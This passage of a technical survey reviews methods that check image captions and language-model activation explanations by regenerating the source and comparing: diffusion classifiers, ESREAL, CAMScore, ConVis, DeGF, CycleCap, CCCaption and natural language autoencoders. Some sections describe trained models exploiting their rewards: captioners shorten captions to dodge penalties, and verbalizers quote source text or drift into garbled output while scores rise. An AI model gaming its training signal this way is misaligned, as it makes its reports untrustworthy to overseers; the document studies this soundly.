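Larger tests have since qualified these results. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on ten benchmarks. The diffusion models often beat CLIP models at judging spatial relations but were weak at counting. Better image generation also does not guarantee better checking. The newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 medium, generates complex scenes better than its predecessors but was less accurate as a classifier, at 39% against 43%.

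The usual objection to the method, that it is slow, matters much less for checking a claim than for naming an object. Li and colleagues needed about 1,000 seconds to classify one ImageNet image, even after dropping unlikely labels early, but most of that time was due to the number of labels. Checking a claim can involve comparing only two descriptions, the caption and one altered copy.

### What dominates the score

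Evidence suggests that diffusion models rely more on shape than on texture when they classify images. This counters another worry, that texture will dominate the likelihood of a whole image, which has to account for every pixel, because most pixels hold fine texture that has nothing to do with the description. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports tests on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 99% of those from Google's diffusion model Imagen matched the shape, compared with 96% of those from people and 21% of those from a standard classifier.

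Jaini and colleagues suspected that noise hides fine detail and so forces the model to rely on shape. When they trained and tested the standard classifier on noisy images, its reliance on shape rose from 21% to 78%. Imagen did much worse than people on images filtered to leave only fine detail, so a false claim about the weave of the sofa's fabric might hardly affect Imagen's score for the description.

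Size is a bigger problem. If errors are spread evenly over the picture and the ball fills 1% of it, doubling the error on the ball raises the total by only 1%. A 2% rise over the half of the picture that the sofa fills has the same effect. Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, using scenes of two to five objects, one clearly larger than the rest. Stable Diffusion 2 had to choose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. When the change affected the largest object, which the correct caption named first, it chose correctly 95% of the time. When the change affected a smaller object and the caption named the largest one last, its accuracy was only 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. OpenCLIP, which uses the same text encoder, fell from almost 100% to 77%. Word order changed along with size, but the errors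 across the picture followed size and hardly depended on order.

Backgrounds had a similar effect. When Fathi and colleagues gave the background a conflicting texture, the diffusion classifier's accuracy at naming the foreground object fell from 91% to 72%, while OpenCLIP's fell from 98% to 90%. The main patterns also appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different design.

A false claim can even improve the score. In pictures of two fruits, such as a strawberry and a banana, Fathi and colleagues had the model choose the colour in "a red strawberry and another object". It chose the right colour in 21% of cases and the other fruit's colour in 64%. The word "strawberry" already implies red, so "a yellow strawberry", though false, adds the banana's colour, which the true caption leaves out. With fruits in unnatural colours, such as orange strawberries and purple bananas, the model was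 right 62% of the time and chose the other fruit's colour 34% of the time. With naturally coloured fruits, OpenCLIP chose the other fruit's colour even more often (87%), so the problem is not limited to denoising.

### Scenes the generator cannot draw

A generator is not a reliable test of claims about things it cannot draw. All three generative classifiers that Jaini and colleagues tested were much worse than people at recognizing rotated objects, and the same models struggled to produce a picture of an upside-down dog.

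Jeong and colleagues studied the connection more directly by having each version of Stable Diffusion classify its own pictures and those made by the other versions, after people had removed pictures that did not match their prompts. The models did well on their own pictures and considerably worse on those made by other versions, with the largest drop for Stable Diffusion 3. Using 5% of the task's data to adjust how much each noise level counted recovered much of that model's drop in performance on real photographs.

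The pictures that people removed point to a weakness in sample-and-compare checks. When the prompt specified where one object was in relation to another, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced an acceptable picture 6 times out of 400, and Stable Diffusion 3 did so 113 times. A caption that wrongly puts the dog to the left of the sofa would therefore seldom lead to a picture that shows the mistake. Likelihood scoring may still detect some of these errors, because the diffusion models often beat CLIP on spatial relations, but CLIP is a weak baseline for that task.

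A label can also score well because the generator failed to draw it. Jaini and colleagues tested Muse, another text-to-image model, as a classifier by having it redraw an image under each possible label and choosing the version closest to the original. For a picture of a bottle with the texture of a bear, the closest versions came from "airplane", "car" and "truck". Muse could not turn the bottle into any of these, so it left the picture almost unchanged. Its accuracy was near chance even on clean images, though Jaini and colleagues acknowledge that another way of using the model might work. In their set-up, the generator had access to the original, which a strict round trip forbids. Similarly, "tit for tat" survived translation by Babelfish because the system returned what it could not process.

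An interpretation can also fit an image well and still be wrong. When the generators were given a photograph of a rock in which people tend to see a face, and a prompt asking for a face, they drew one in the right place and pose. Jaini and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share some human illusions. A check can therefore accept "a face" for a picture of a rock if it has no competing interpretation to compare. The face in the tree bark was rejected only because the system also had a model of the tree.

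### Inverse graphics

In *inverse graphics*, the description of an image is a list of the objects in the scene, with their positions, shapes, colours and lighting. A drawing program redraws the image from this list.

The system behind the tree-bark example is an early version that works in two dimensions. As Yuille and Kersten explain, it divides an image into regions and gives each one a type (face, letter, texture or shading), a boundary and settings for its appearance. It then searches for the best description by making small changes, such as adding a region, splitting one in two or moving a boundary. Bottom-up detectors suggest the changes, and the system uses the generative models to accept or reject each one. It can then redraw the whole image from the final description.

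This format suits checking single claims because each setting is a claim that one can change without changing the others. If the description has a grey sofa, one can change the colour to brown, redraw the picture and see whether the match gets worse. The drawing program also produces the same picture every time when all its settings are fixed, so unlike a text-to-image model, it does not add a sofa colour that the description leaves out.

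The method's weakness is that it can describe only the kinds of object it has models of. A system with models only of faces, letters, textures and shading cannot describe a dog. Adding more kinds of object lets the system describe more images, but also gives it more ways to explain the same image. In an example from Yuille and Kersten, a letter B partly hidden by a black bar looks exactly like a few fragments that happen to line up with the bar. Both descriptions reproduce the image perfectly, so comparing the result with the original does not distinguish them. The system selects the B only because its prior makes such a coincidence improbable.

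The diffusion models in the 2025 and 2026 tests accept any wording rather than a limited vocabulary. But a sentence has no separate setting for each claim, so it is harder to tell which words affected the picture.

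## How well does regenerating the picture expose false claims in a caption?

To find a false claim in a caption, a check has to trace a difference between the original and regenerated pictures back to the words that caused it. The fullest early attempt is ESREAL, the system Kim and colleagues used to catch the invented tennis racket. It tests objects, their attributes and their positions separately, then uses the results to train the captioner.

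### Tracing a difference back to a word

ESREAL works in five steps.

1. SDXL Turbo, a fast text-to-image model, draws four pictures from the caption.
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds the part of an image matching a phrase, looks for the caption's objects in each new picture. It then looks in the original photograph for the objects it found.
3. For each object found in both, the system compares the two regions with CLIP. It also compares the positions of objects that the caption relates to each other.
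4. Each mismatch produces a penalty, which goes to the word responsible.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the captioner so that penalized words become less likely.

The penalties range from −1 to 0.

- An object word gets −1 if the detector finds the object in the new picture but not in the photograph.
- If the detector finds the object in both, the word gets (sim − 1)/2, where sim is the CLIP similarity of the two regions. This penalty targets wrong attributes, such as a "red traffic light" that is green in the photograph.
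- A positional word such as "left" gets (cos θ − 1)/2. Imagine an arrow from one object to the other in each picture, with θ as the angle between the two arrows. The penalty is 0 if they point the same way, −0.5 at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

For the caption "a dog on a sofa beside a red ball", ESREAL would give the word "ball" −1 if the generator drew the ball. It would not check "on" or "beside", because neither is among the 20 positional words Kim and colleagues listed. It also compares positions only within the flat picture, so its test of "behind" ignores depth.

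The attribute penalty reaches zero only when the similarity is 1, so a correctly described object still receives a small penalty unless the two regions match perfectly. In two of the paper's examples, "bench" and "train" each received −0.3, although the detector had found both objects in the photographs. A captioner can avoid these small penalties by mentioning fewer objects, which helps explain why captions became shorter without the reward for whole-picture similarity. The full reward therefore gives the word penalties a weight of 0.8 and whole-picture similarity 0.2. It also includes a small penalty for diverging from the original model.

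Kim and colleagues trained three captioners on about 14,600 photographs without human captions. They counted invented objects with CHAIR, a 2018 measure from Rohrbach and colleagues that compares the objects mentioned in a caption with those known to be in the image. They used a separate automatic checker to estimate how many descriptive statements were free of errors.

| Captioner | Captions with an invented object | Share of real objects covered | Statements without errors |
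|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 64% → 43% | 45% → 42% | 74% → 78% |
| InstructBLIP | 48% → 35% | 36% → 34% | 71% → 78% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 67% → 62% | 44% → 44% | 72% → 72% |

The captions of the first two models became clearly more truthful and slightly less complete. Coverage stayed level for the third model, although Kim and colleagues write that coverage improved. The gain in truthfulness also depended on the training photographs. When they trained InstructBLIP on 32,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the share of captions with an invented object fell only from 48% to 45%.

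The ESREAL paper also tests the detector directly. GPT-4 falsified human-written captions by adding an object, changing an attribute or altering a relation, and ESREAL scored both versions. It penalized the false version more heavily in 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the errors may have been easy to catch. One example in the instructions to GPT-4 adds "There is a sport car" as a separate sentence at the start of a caption about horses on a beach. Choosing between two versions is also easier than deciding whether a single caption contains an error.

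Scoring one caption with four pictures took 3.27 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). InstructBLIP's training used 800 batches of 64 captions, so computing the rewards alone would take about 47 GPU-hours at that rate.

### Scoring finished captions

Cui and colleagues' CAMScore uses their three kinds of comparison to grade captions without training the captioner. A frozen text-to-image model, FLUX.1 [dev], generates one picture from the caption. The comparisons then produce five numbers, for pixels, overall meaning, matching objects, object positions and depth. A small neural network fitted to human ratings combines these into a score.

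CAMScore's rank correlation with 17,000 expert ratings of captions for 5,664 photographs was 55.6 out of 100. CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the photograph directly, reached 51.2, and PAC-S, a retrained version of CLIPScore, reached 54.3. If there were no ties, CAMScore would agree with the experts on the order of about 78% of caption pairs and CLIPScore on about 76%, so drawing a picture from the caption added little.

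Even this small advantage is uncertain. Unlike CLIPScore, CAMScore uses a network trained on human ratings, and Cui and colleagues stopped its training at the point that gave the best rank correlation. They do not describe keeping the ratings used for training separate from those used for testing.

Another test compared each measure's choice between two captions with the choice of most of 48 people. CAMScore matched the majority on 85.8% of pairs and CLIPScore on 80.9%. When one caption belonged to a different photograph, both measures almost always matched the majority (99.6% and 99.3%). CAMScore's largest advantage, 68.8% against 55.9%, came on pairs in which both captions were correct. This advantage cannot come from detecting false claims, but it is evidence that CAMScore captures people's preferences among accurate captions.

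Its design also makes it better suited to finding omissions than invented objects. Removing the comparison of overall meaning lowered the correlation with experts from 55.6 to 43.5, while removing the object comparison lowered it only to 51.4. But a small invented object, such as a ball, may barely affect the overall meaning. In the object comparison, Cui and colleagues add the maximum penalty for each missing object when the photograph contains more objects than the new picture. They describe no such penalty for extra objects. If the photograph shows a dog and a sofa and the new picture adds a ball, the dog and sofa can be matched and the ball left over without a penalty.

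The comparator can also score a good caption below a worse one. For a drawing of sweets, people rated "A doodle of various sweets" at 0.89 and "A photo of various sweets" at 0.42, but CAMScore gave them 0.52 and 0.58. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the object detector, which works poorly on images that are not realistic photographs. They also acknowledge that generating pictures takes more time and computing power than detecting objects.

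### Correcting a caption as the model writes it

Two other methods use a regenerated picture to change the caption, without any training. The model writes a draft, and a generator draws it. The model then writes the caption again, and at each word the method compares the model's predictions from the photograph with its predictions from the new picture. If the draft mentions a ball that isn't in the photograph and the generator draws one, the new picture should make "ball" much more likely than the photograph does.

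Park, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *ConVis*, subtract some of the new picture's influence:

combined score = (1 + α) × score with the photograph − α × score with the new picture

A higher score makes a word more probable, and α sets the strength of the correction. ConVis averages the result over four pictures, each generated from a different draft.

Suppose the model has written "a dog on a sofa beside a" and must choose between "ball" and "cushion". With the photograph, "ball" scores 2.0 and "cushion" 1.6, which gives "ball" a probability of 60%. With a new picture that shows a ball, the scores are 4.0 and 1.0. If α is 1, the combined scores are:

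- ball: 2 × 2.0 − 4.0 = 0.0
- cushion: 2 × 1.6 − 1.0 = 2.2

The probability of "ball" falls to 10%. But if the generator leaves the ball out, "ball" might score only 0.5 with the new picture. Its combined score would then be 3.5, compared with 2.2 for "cushion", and its probability would rise to 79%. The method can therefore reinforce a false claim when the generator leaves it out of the picture.

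Park and colleagues tested ConVis on three sets of 500 COCO photographs. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an invented object. Greedy search picks the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps several partial captions and chooses the most probable one overall. OPERA and HALC are earlier methods for reducing hallucinations.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | mPLUG-Owl2 | MiniGPT-4 |
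|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 22.4 | 22.2 | 34.0 |
| Beam search | 19.5 | 18.3 | 31.1 |
| Best earlier method | 18.5 (OPERA) | 18.2 (OPERA) | 24.2 (HALC) |
| ConVis | 18.4 | 17.6 | 23.5 |

ConVis did best on all three models, but on two of them it beat beam search, which doesn't require generating pictures, by about one point or less. For mPLUG-Owl2, ConVis's results also varied widely between the three sets, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The improvement for MiniGPT-4 was much larger.

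ConVis did not help with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, averaging 78.6 against 78.7 for greedy search. Park and colleagues explain that the new picture shows only what the draft caption mentions. If the draft describes a fruit stall, the new picture is little help with a question about a bed. The method also requires four drafts, four generated pictures and five predictions for each word instead of one.

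Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Decoding with Generative Feedback for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, first tested whether a poor reconstruction indicates hallucination. They had LLaVA-1.5 caption 1,000 images, used Stable Diffusion to generate a new image from each caption, and measured the CLIP similarity between the original and generated images. Similarity had a correlation of −0.63 with the share of mentioned objects that were invented. If that figure was calculated from individual captions, similarity accounts for about 40% of the variation in hallucination. But the paper's chart averages the error rate over bands of similarity, which can make the relationship look stronger than it is for individual captions.

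DeGF either strengthens or corrects each prediction. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1, to measure how far the word probabilities from the photograph differ from those from the new picture. Below a threshold, DeGF treats the new picture as confirmation and adds its scores to the photograph's. Above the threshold, it subtracts them, as ConVis does. This protects true claims because an object that is in the photograph should make the same word likely in both pictures.

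It can also reinforce a mistake the model is already confident in. In the example above, the new picture raised the probability of "ball" from 60% to 95%, a divergence of about 0.14. If the probability had been 90% from the photograph alone and 98% from the new picture, the divergence would be only about 0.02. With a threshold between these two divergences, DeGF would correct the mistake in the first case but strengthen it in the second.

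Large divergences were more common for wrong answers than for right ones on 3,000 yes-or-no questions. Zhang and colleagues report that DeGF outperformed earlier methods on six benchmarks with LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, all models from 2023. DeGF needs a draft, one new picture and two predictions per word for each answer, so it adds less computation than ConVis.

### More truthful, or only more thorough?

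Training on the similarity of whole pictures is simpler than ESREAL's method because it does not have to find which words caused a mismatch. In CycleCap, by Krestenitis and colleagues, the captioner writes eight captions for each photograph and Stable Diffusion 3 draws a picture from each. Training then makes the captions whose pictures best match the photograph more likely. For about 83,000 photographs, this requires about 660,000 pictures. Training took 270 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 430 for the largest.

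The next table reports completeness and hallucination separately. Completeness is the share of an image's objects that the captions cover. MMHal, the 96-question benchmark from the earlier comparison of similarity measures, measures hallucination.

| Captioner | Object coverage (0–100) | MMHal (0–6, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 73.35 → 77.35 | 3.29 → 3.36 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 73.10 → 76.94 | 3.63 → 3.71 |
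| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 72.30 → 76.92 | 3.78 → 4.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 77.86 → 79.32 | 3.85 → 4.02 |

Coverage rose by about four points or more for the three smaller models. The hallucination results also improved, but only slightly for two of the models. A rise of 0.07 in the average score on 96 questions is about seven extra points out of a possible 576. MMHal does not show whether the new captions contain fewer false claims, because it does not score captions and its highest marks go to answers that are well reasoned as well as accurate.

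This gap is serious because the captions are long. In one of the paper's examples, the original model described a snorkeller over a coral reef in about 90 words, and the trained model used about 260. If the proportion of false claims stayed the same, the longer caption would contain nearly three times as many.

Two earlier projects used reconstructed images to build training sets that pair better captions with worse ones. For *RICO*, Wang and colleagues trained a model, RICO-Flash, on about 10,000 pairs of original captions and GPT-4o's revisions. For CycleReward (2025), Bahng and colleagues collected captions from 11 models and ranked them by how well Stable Diffusion 3 could rebuild the photographs from them, which gave 398,000 pairs. Krestenitis and colleagues compared both approaches with their own, using Qwen2-VL-7B for all three. CompreCap combines object coverage with the accuracy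 of attributes and relations, while CapsBench measures how many questions about an image a language model can answer from the caption alone.

| Training | CompreCap (0–100) | CapsBench (0–100) | MMHal (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.73 | 74.17 | 3.85 |
| CycleReward pairs | 62.03 | 74.27 | 3.95 |
| RICO-Flash | 62.93 | 75.30 | 3.92 |
| CycleCap | 63.06 | 76.38 | 4.02 |

RICO-Flash gained more than the CycleReward model on the two caption benchmarks and slightly less on MMHal, where the 0.03 difference is too small to rank them for truthfulness. A competing team reported these results, using a CycleReward model it trained itself on the published pairs.

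Comparing CycleCap with ESREAL suggests that the form of the reward matters. ESREAL's penalties on particular words reduced invented objects but also slightly reduced coverage, while CycleCap's whole-picture reward clearly increased coverage and had a less certain effect on truthfulness. The comparison is not controlled, because the two projects used different captioners and benchmarks, but it agrees with ESREAL's own test, in which whole-picture similarity alone removed few false claims.

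### One reward for each fault

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, deal with the problem by rewarding completeness and correctness separately. They treat an image x and a caption y as sets of basic facts, B(x) and B(y), and define:

completeness = |B(x) ∩ B(y)| / |B(x)|

correctness = |B(x) ∩ B(y)| / |B(y)|

Here |B(x) ∩ B(y)| is the number of facts that the image and the caption share. Correctness is what earlier sections called support. A reward for completeness alone does not penalize a captioner for mentioning a ball that isn't in the image.

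Nobody can list every fact in a photograph, so the method approximates both fractions with questions. For completeness, several models write questions about the image in advance, about ten per image. A judge model then tries to answer them from the caption without seeing the image:

R_comp = number of questions answered correctly / number of questions asked

For correctness, a model splits the caption into separate claims, and a judge that sees the image rates each one from 0 to 1:

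R_corr = sum of the ratings / number of claims rated

The total reward is 0.05 × R_comp + 0.95 × R_corr. Tang and colleagues weighted correctness much more heavily than completeness because hallucinations are rare. Most captions of the same image therefore get similar correctness scores, and the differences between them need a large weight to have any effect.

One experiment compared the two rewards by training Qwen3-VL-2B with each alone and with both. The test sets included ChartQA, which contains charts, and OCRBench, which contains images with text.

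| Reward | Completeness, charts | Correctness, charts | Completeness, text | Correctness, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| Completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| Correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| Both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

With the correctness reward alone, captions of images with text became slightly more accurate but left out much more. With the completeness reward alone, correctness rose slightly on charts and fell slightly on text, so that reward did not consistently cause hallucinations. Only the combination of the two rewards improved both correctness and completeness on both kinds of image.

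CapRL, an earlier model trained only to help a judge answer questions, provides stronger evidence against rewarding completeness alone. It scored higher than the model it started from on average completeness (51.1 compared with 45.8) but slightly lower on average correctness (66.9 compared with 67.8). Tang and colleagues explain that a caption can earn the reward by answering the chosen questions and still contain invented details that no question covers.

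CCCaption does not redraw the image, so its results apply to round-trip training only by analogy. A regenerated picture can show an invented ball even if nobody thought to ask about it. But a false claim that doesn't change the picture goes unpenalized, as does a detail that no question covers. CCCaption's correctness judge could check such a claim against the photograph, but the judge is Qwen3-VL-2B, the same model that the method trains, so it may repeat the captioner's mistakes.

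### False alarms caused by the generator

A generator can also make a true claim look false by drawing it badly. ESREAL's 78% success rate reflects both these errors and the false claims that the system missed, without separating them. The likely effect of bad drawing depends on the kind of claim.

Correct claims about spatial relations risk being penalized, since Stable Diffusion 3 usually failed to draw such relations acceptably in tests by Jeong and colleagues. If a caption correctly places a dog to the left of a chair but the generator draws it on the right, ESREAL gives the word "left" a penalty of −1.

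Negation can also mislead ESREAL. If a correct caption includes the phrase "no ball on the sofa," the generator may still draw a ball because the word appears in the text. The detector will then find a ball in the new picture but not in the photograph, and ESREAL will give the caption its full penalty for an invented object.

If the image generator draws two dogs for "three dogs", a correct count can look wrong. This may have affected GPT-4o's revisions in *RICO*. On a benchmark that Krestenitis and colleagues used to test different aspects of captions, RICO-Flash scored 57.9 for counting objects, below the original model's 60.7. But CycleCap scored 65.7 with the same image generator, so the generator's miscounting cannot fully explain RICO-Flash's lower score.

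That result also shows that an unreliable generator can still be useful for training. With Stable Diffusion 3, CycleCap's score for spatial relations rose from 69.1 to 71.3, and its score for written text from 97.0 to 97.9. One likely reason is that CycleCap compares eight captions of the same photograph. If the generator misspells a shop sign in all eight pictures, the error lowers every score by a similar amount and hardly affects the ranking. A check on a single caption has no ranking to rely on, so the same misspelling lowers the caption's only score.

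Long captions can exceed the image generator's input limit, which is 77 tokens for the generators used in ESREAL and ConVis. Both needed extra software to get past this limit. The software lets the generator receive the end of the caption, but does not guarantee that it will draw everything described there.

Park and colleagues tested how generator quality affects ConVis overall by running it with three text-to-image models. They ranked the generators by CLIPScore, which here measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

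| Generator | Match to prompt | Invented objects, LLaVA-1.5 | Invented objects, mPLUG-Owl2 | Invented objects, MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-SD1.5 | 30.9 | 20.2% | 19.4% | 28.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 32.3 | 18.8% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| Hyper-SDXL | 32.9 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 24.4% |

The best image generator gave the lowest rate of invented objects for every captioner, though the ranking of the other two varied. In CycleCap, the choice of generator mattered less. When Krestenitis and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion 3 with FLUX.1-schnell, Qwen2-VL-2B's object coverage fell from 76.9 to 76.0 and its MMHal score from 3.71 to 3.65.

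### Variation between random seeds

The same caption can score well or badly depending on the random seed, the number that sets the starting noise for a picture. Kim and colleagues found that ESREAL scored the true caption higher more often when it generated more pictures per caption. If the random errors in the scores are independent, averaging the scores from four pictures halves the typical error. Averaging doesn't correct a fault that appears in all four pictures, such as a missing ball the generator never draws.

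In CycleCap, chance differences could do more damage because of the way training compares captions. The method subtracts the group's average score from each caption's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones. With two captions, scores of 0.700 and 0.702 produce the same training signal as scores of 0.50 and 0.70. If two captions are equally good but one happens to get a higher-scoring picture, training will favour that caption as strongly as if it were much better. Fixing the seed for each photograph, as Krestenitis and colleagues do, reduces this risk, but a small change in wording can still alter unrelated parts of the picture.

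### Claims that a picture cannot test

The photograph of the dog on the sofa could be captioned "Bella, adopted in 2019, is waiting for a walk because the rain has stopped" or "Max, adopted in 2021, is waiting for dinner because the children are home." A generator could reasonably draw the same dog from both, so the name, date, purpose and cause may all be false without making the reconstruction any worse. A better generator would not solve this problem, because the photograph does not show whether these details are true.

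Captioners often write such claims. In one example from Kim and colleagues, LLaVA mentioned a book on a bed, "possibly for the woman and the boy to read together". ESREAL can check for the book but has no penalty for the claimed purpose. Another LLaVA caption describes a man in a horse-drawn carriage as enjoying the ride, and the ESREAL-trained model's caption includes the same claim. In a CycleCap example, the trained model added that a man in a red suit was "possibly a villain or a charismatic leader".

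Some of these claims have visible signs. "A street in the 1920s" should produce a picture with old cars and clothes, so modern cars in the original photograph would count against it, but the check would not distinguish 1924 from 1926. For "the dog is wet because it fell in the pond", the check can test for a wet dog and perhaps a pond, but the same picture would fit a dog that had jumped in. A smile may support "the man is happy" without showing what he is happy about.

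A text-to-image model may be able to draw a famous person or fictional character from the name alone, so a wrong name can produce the wrong face or costume. This may be why CycleCap's score for identifying characters rose from 54.8 to 58.7 with Stable Diffusion 3 and to 62.7 with FLUX.1 [dev]. The generator has no face to connect with a private person's name, so it will draw someone who fits the rest of the caption. Even a wrong famous name could pass if the photograph shows a lookalike, because the check tests only resemblance.

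## How are descriptions of a language model's internal activity checked?

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that represents a language model's internal state at one layer and one position in a text. A person cannot check a description of an activation by looking at the vector, as they could check a caption by looking at the photograph. The vector typically has thousands of entries, which don't show a reader whether the model is about to write a rhyme or has noticed a trick question. There is therefore no reference description to compare a new one with. Comparing two vectors, however, takes only simple arithmetic, which makes a round trip attractive. If a second model can rebuild the vector from a description alone, the description must contain information about it.

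### Simulating a neuron from its explanation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) describes an early check of this kind. It tests descriptions of single neurons, the units of a network that each produce one number for every token of text.

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activity at each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
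2. A simulator, also GPT-4, reads the explanation and some passages without the marks, and predicts the neuron's activity at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

The simulator receives the passages as well as the explanation, so this test is looser than redrawing a photograph from its caption. It is closer to the code check by Allamanis and colleagues, in which the generator also received the rest of the program.

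Bills and colleagues generated explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Most scored poorly, and only a little over 1,000, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more.

An explanation can score 0.8 and still be partly wrong. Suppose a neuron is active on just two words in a thousand, "Toyota" and "Honda", and equally active on both. The explanation is "Japanese car makers", so the simulator also predicts activity on "Mazda", where the neuron is inactive. The correlation is still 0.82, although a third of the predicted activity is wrong. If the passages don't mention Mazda, the correlation is 1.

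Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested these explanations more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether a neuron responded to everything its explanation covered and to nothing else, and whether changing the neuron's activity changed the model's behaviour as the explanation implied. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

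Researchers have since turned from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations using many more units, which are often easier to interpret. There can be millions of these features, too many for people to explain by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* automates the explanations and introduces five new ways to score them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for the interpretability site Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) complain that scoring explanations costs even more than writing them, and that the explanations depend on subjective choices, such as how to word the prompt and which data to show the explaining model. An explanation of a feature also has to fit every text in which the feature is active, so it does not describe what the model is doing at one point in one text.

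### A verbalizer and a reconstructor

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes a whole activation at once. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Each NLA consists of two models that begin as copies of the target, the language model under study.

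The describer, called the *verbalizer*, is prompted to write four or five snippets of text describing a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the numbers that would normally represent that token. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens without access to the text that the target was processing.

The *reconstructor* is the generator. It keeps only the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, about two thirds of the way through the model for the main Claude NLAs. It takes the explanation as input, and a learned linear map turns its internal state at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

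The comparator is the squared distance between the two vectors. Averaged over many activations h and explanations z, it gives the loss that training tries to reduce:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from z. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to length 1, so only their direction matters. They report quality as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

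FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The vector h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared distance is 0.50 between activations and h̄, and 0.20 between activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60. The FVE is an average over many activations, so it measures the performance of the pair of models rather than the quality of any single explanation.

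The pair can take a shortcut by copying the original text into the explanation. The reconstructor began as part of the target, so reading that text should put it in much the same state as the target. Explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the text. They cannot reproduce all of it, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train on activations from texts longer than the explanations, but even a short quotation can help the reconstructor a lot. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on only the last 12 tokens of each text. It reached an FVE of 0.64 without any explanation.

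### How the two models learn

At first, neither model works. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has not been trained on input with an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and record the target's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage and writes a summary listing the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

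The summaries are guesses, because Claude sees the passage but not the activation. The prompt tells it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". One passage, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary notes the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to finish the word "Joseon". Both points are reasonable, but they come from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

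The main training then repeats this loop:

1. The target processes ordinary text, and the researchers collect a batch of its activations.
2. The verbalizer writes explanations of each activation.
3. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each explanation.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the explanations with the smallest errors more likely, using the reward r = −‖h − AR(z)‖².
5. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, with the explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets.

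The two models need different kinds of training because the error depends on them in different ways. The reconstructor's output is a vector, so training can use calculus to work out how to adjust the model to bring that vector closer to the original. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it chooses, so it has to learn by trying out explanations and favoring those that score well. For the open models, the reward is based on comparing several explanations of the same activation, much as CycleCap does with captions of the same photograph.

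The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their FVE rose. A penalty on the reward also helps keep the explanations readable. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. In Bazzani and Mossing's version, the reference model is the verbalizer at the start of reinforcement learning, and the penalty has a weight of 0.01. The penalty discourages strange wording, but it may be no larger for a false sentence in the usual style than for a true one. Even with the penalty, writing quality declined steadily during training.

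The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size took several times as much training. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) dates his post, "Cycle-consistent activation oracles", to March 2026, two months before Anthropic's paper. His version also has a supervised warm start, reinforcement learning on reconstruction and a KL penalty. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1%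 by chance. He took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle was working, "not that the descriptions are good". Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on activations, classified the same activations better than his explanations did.

### Which claims are true?

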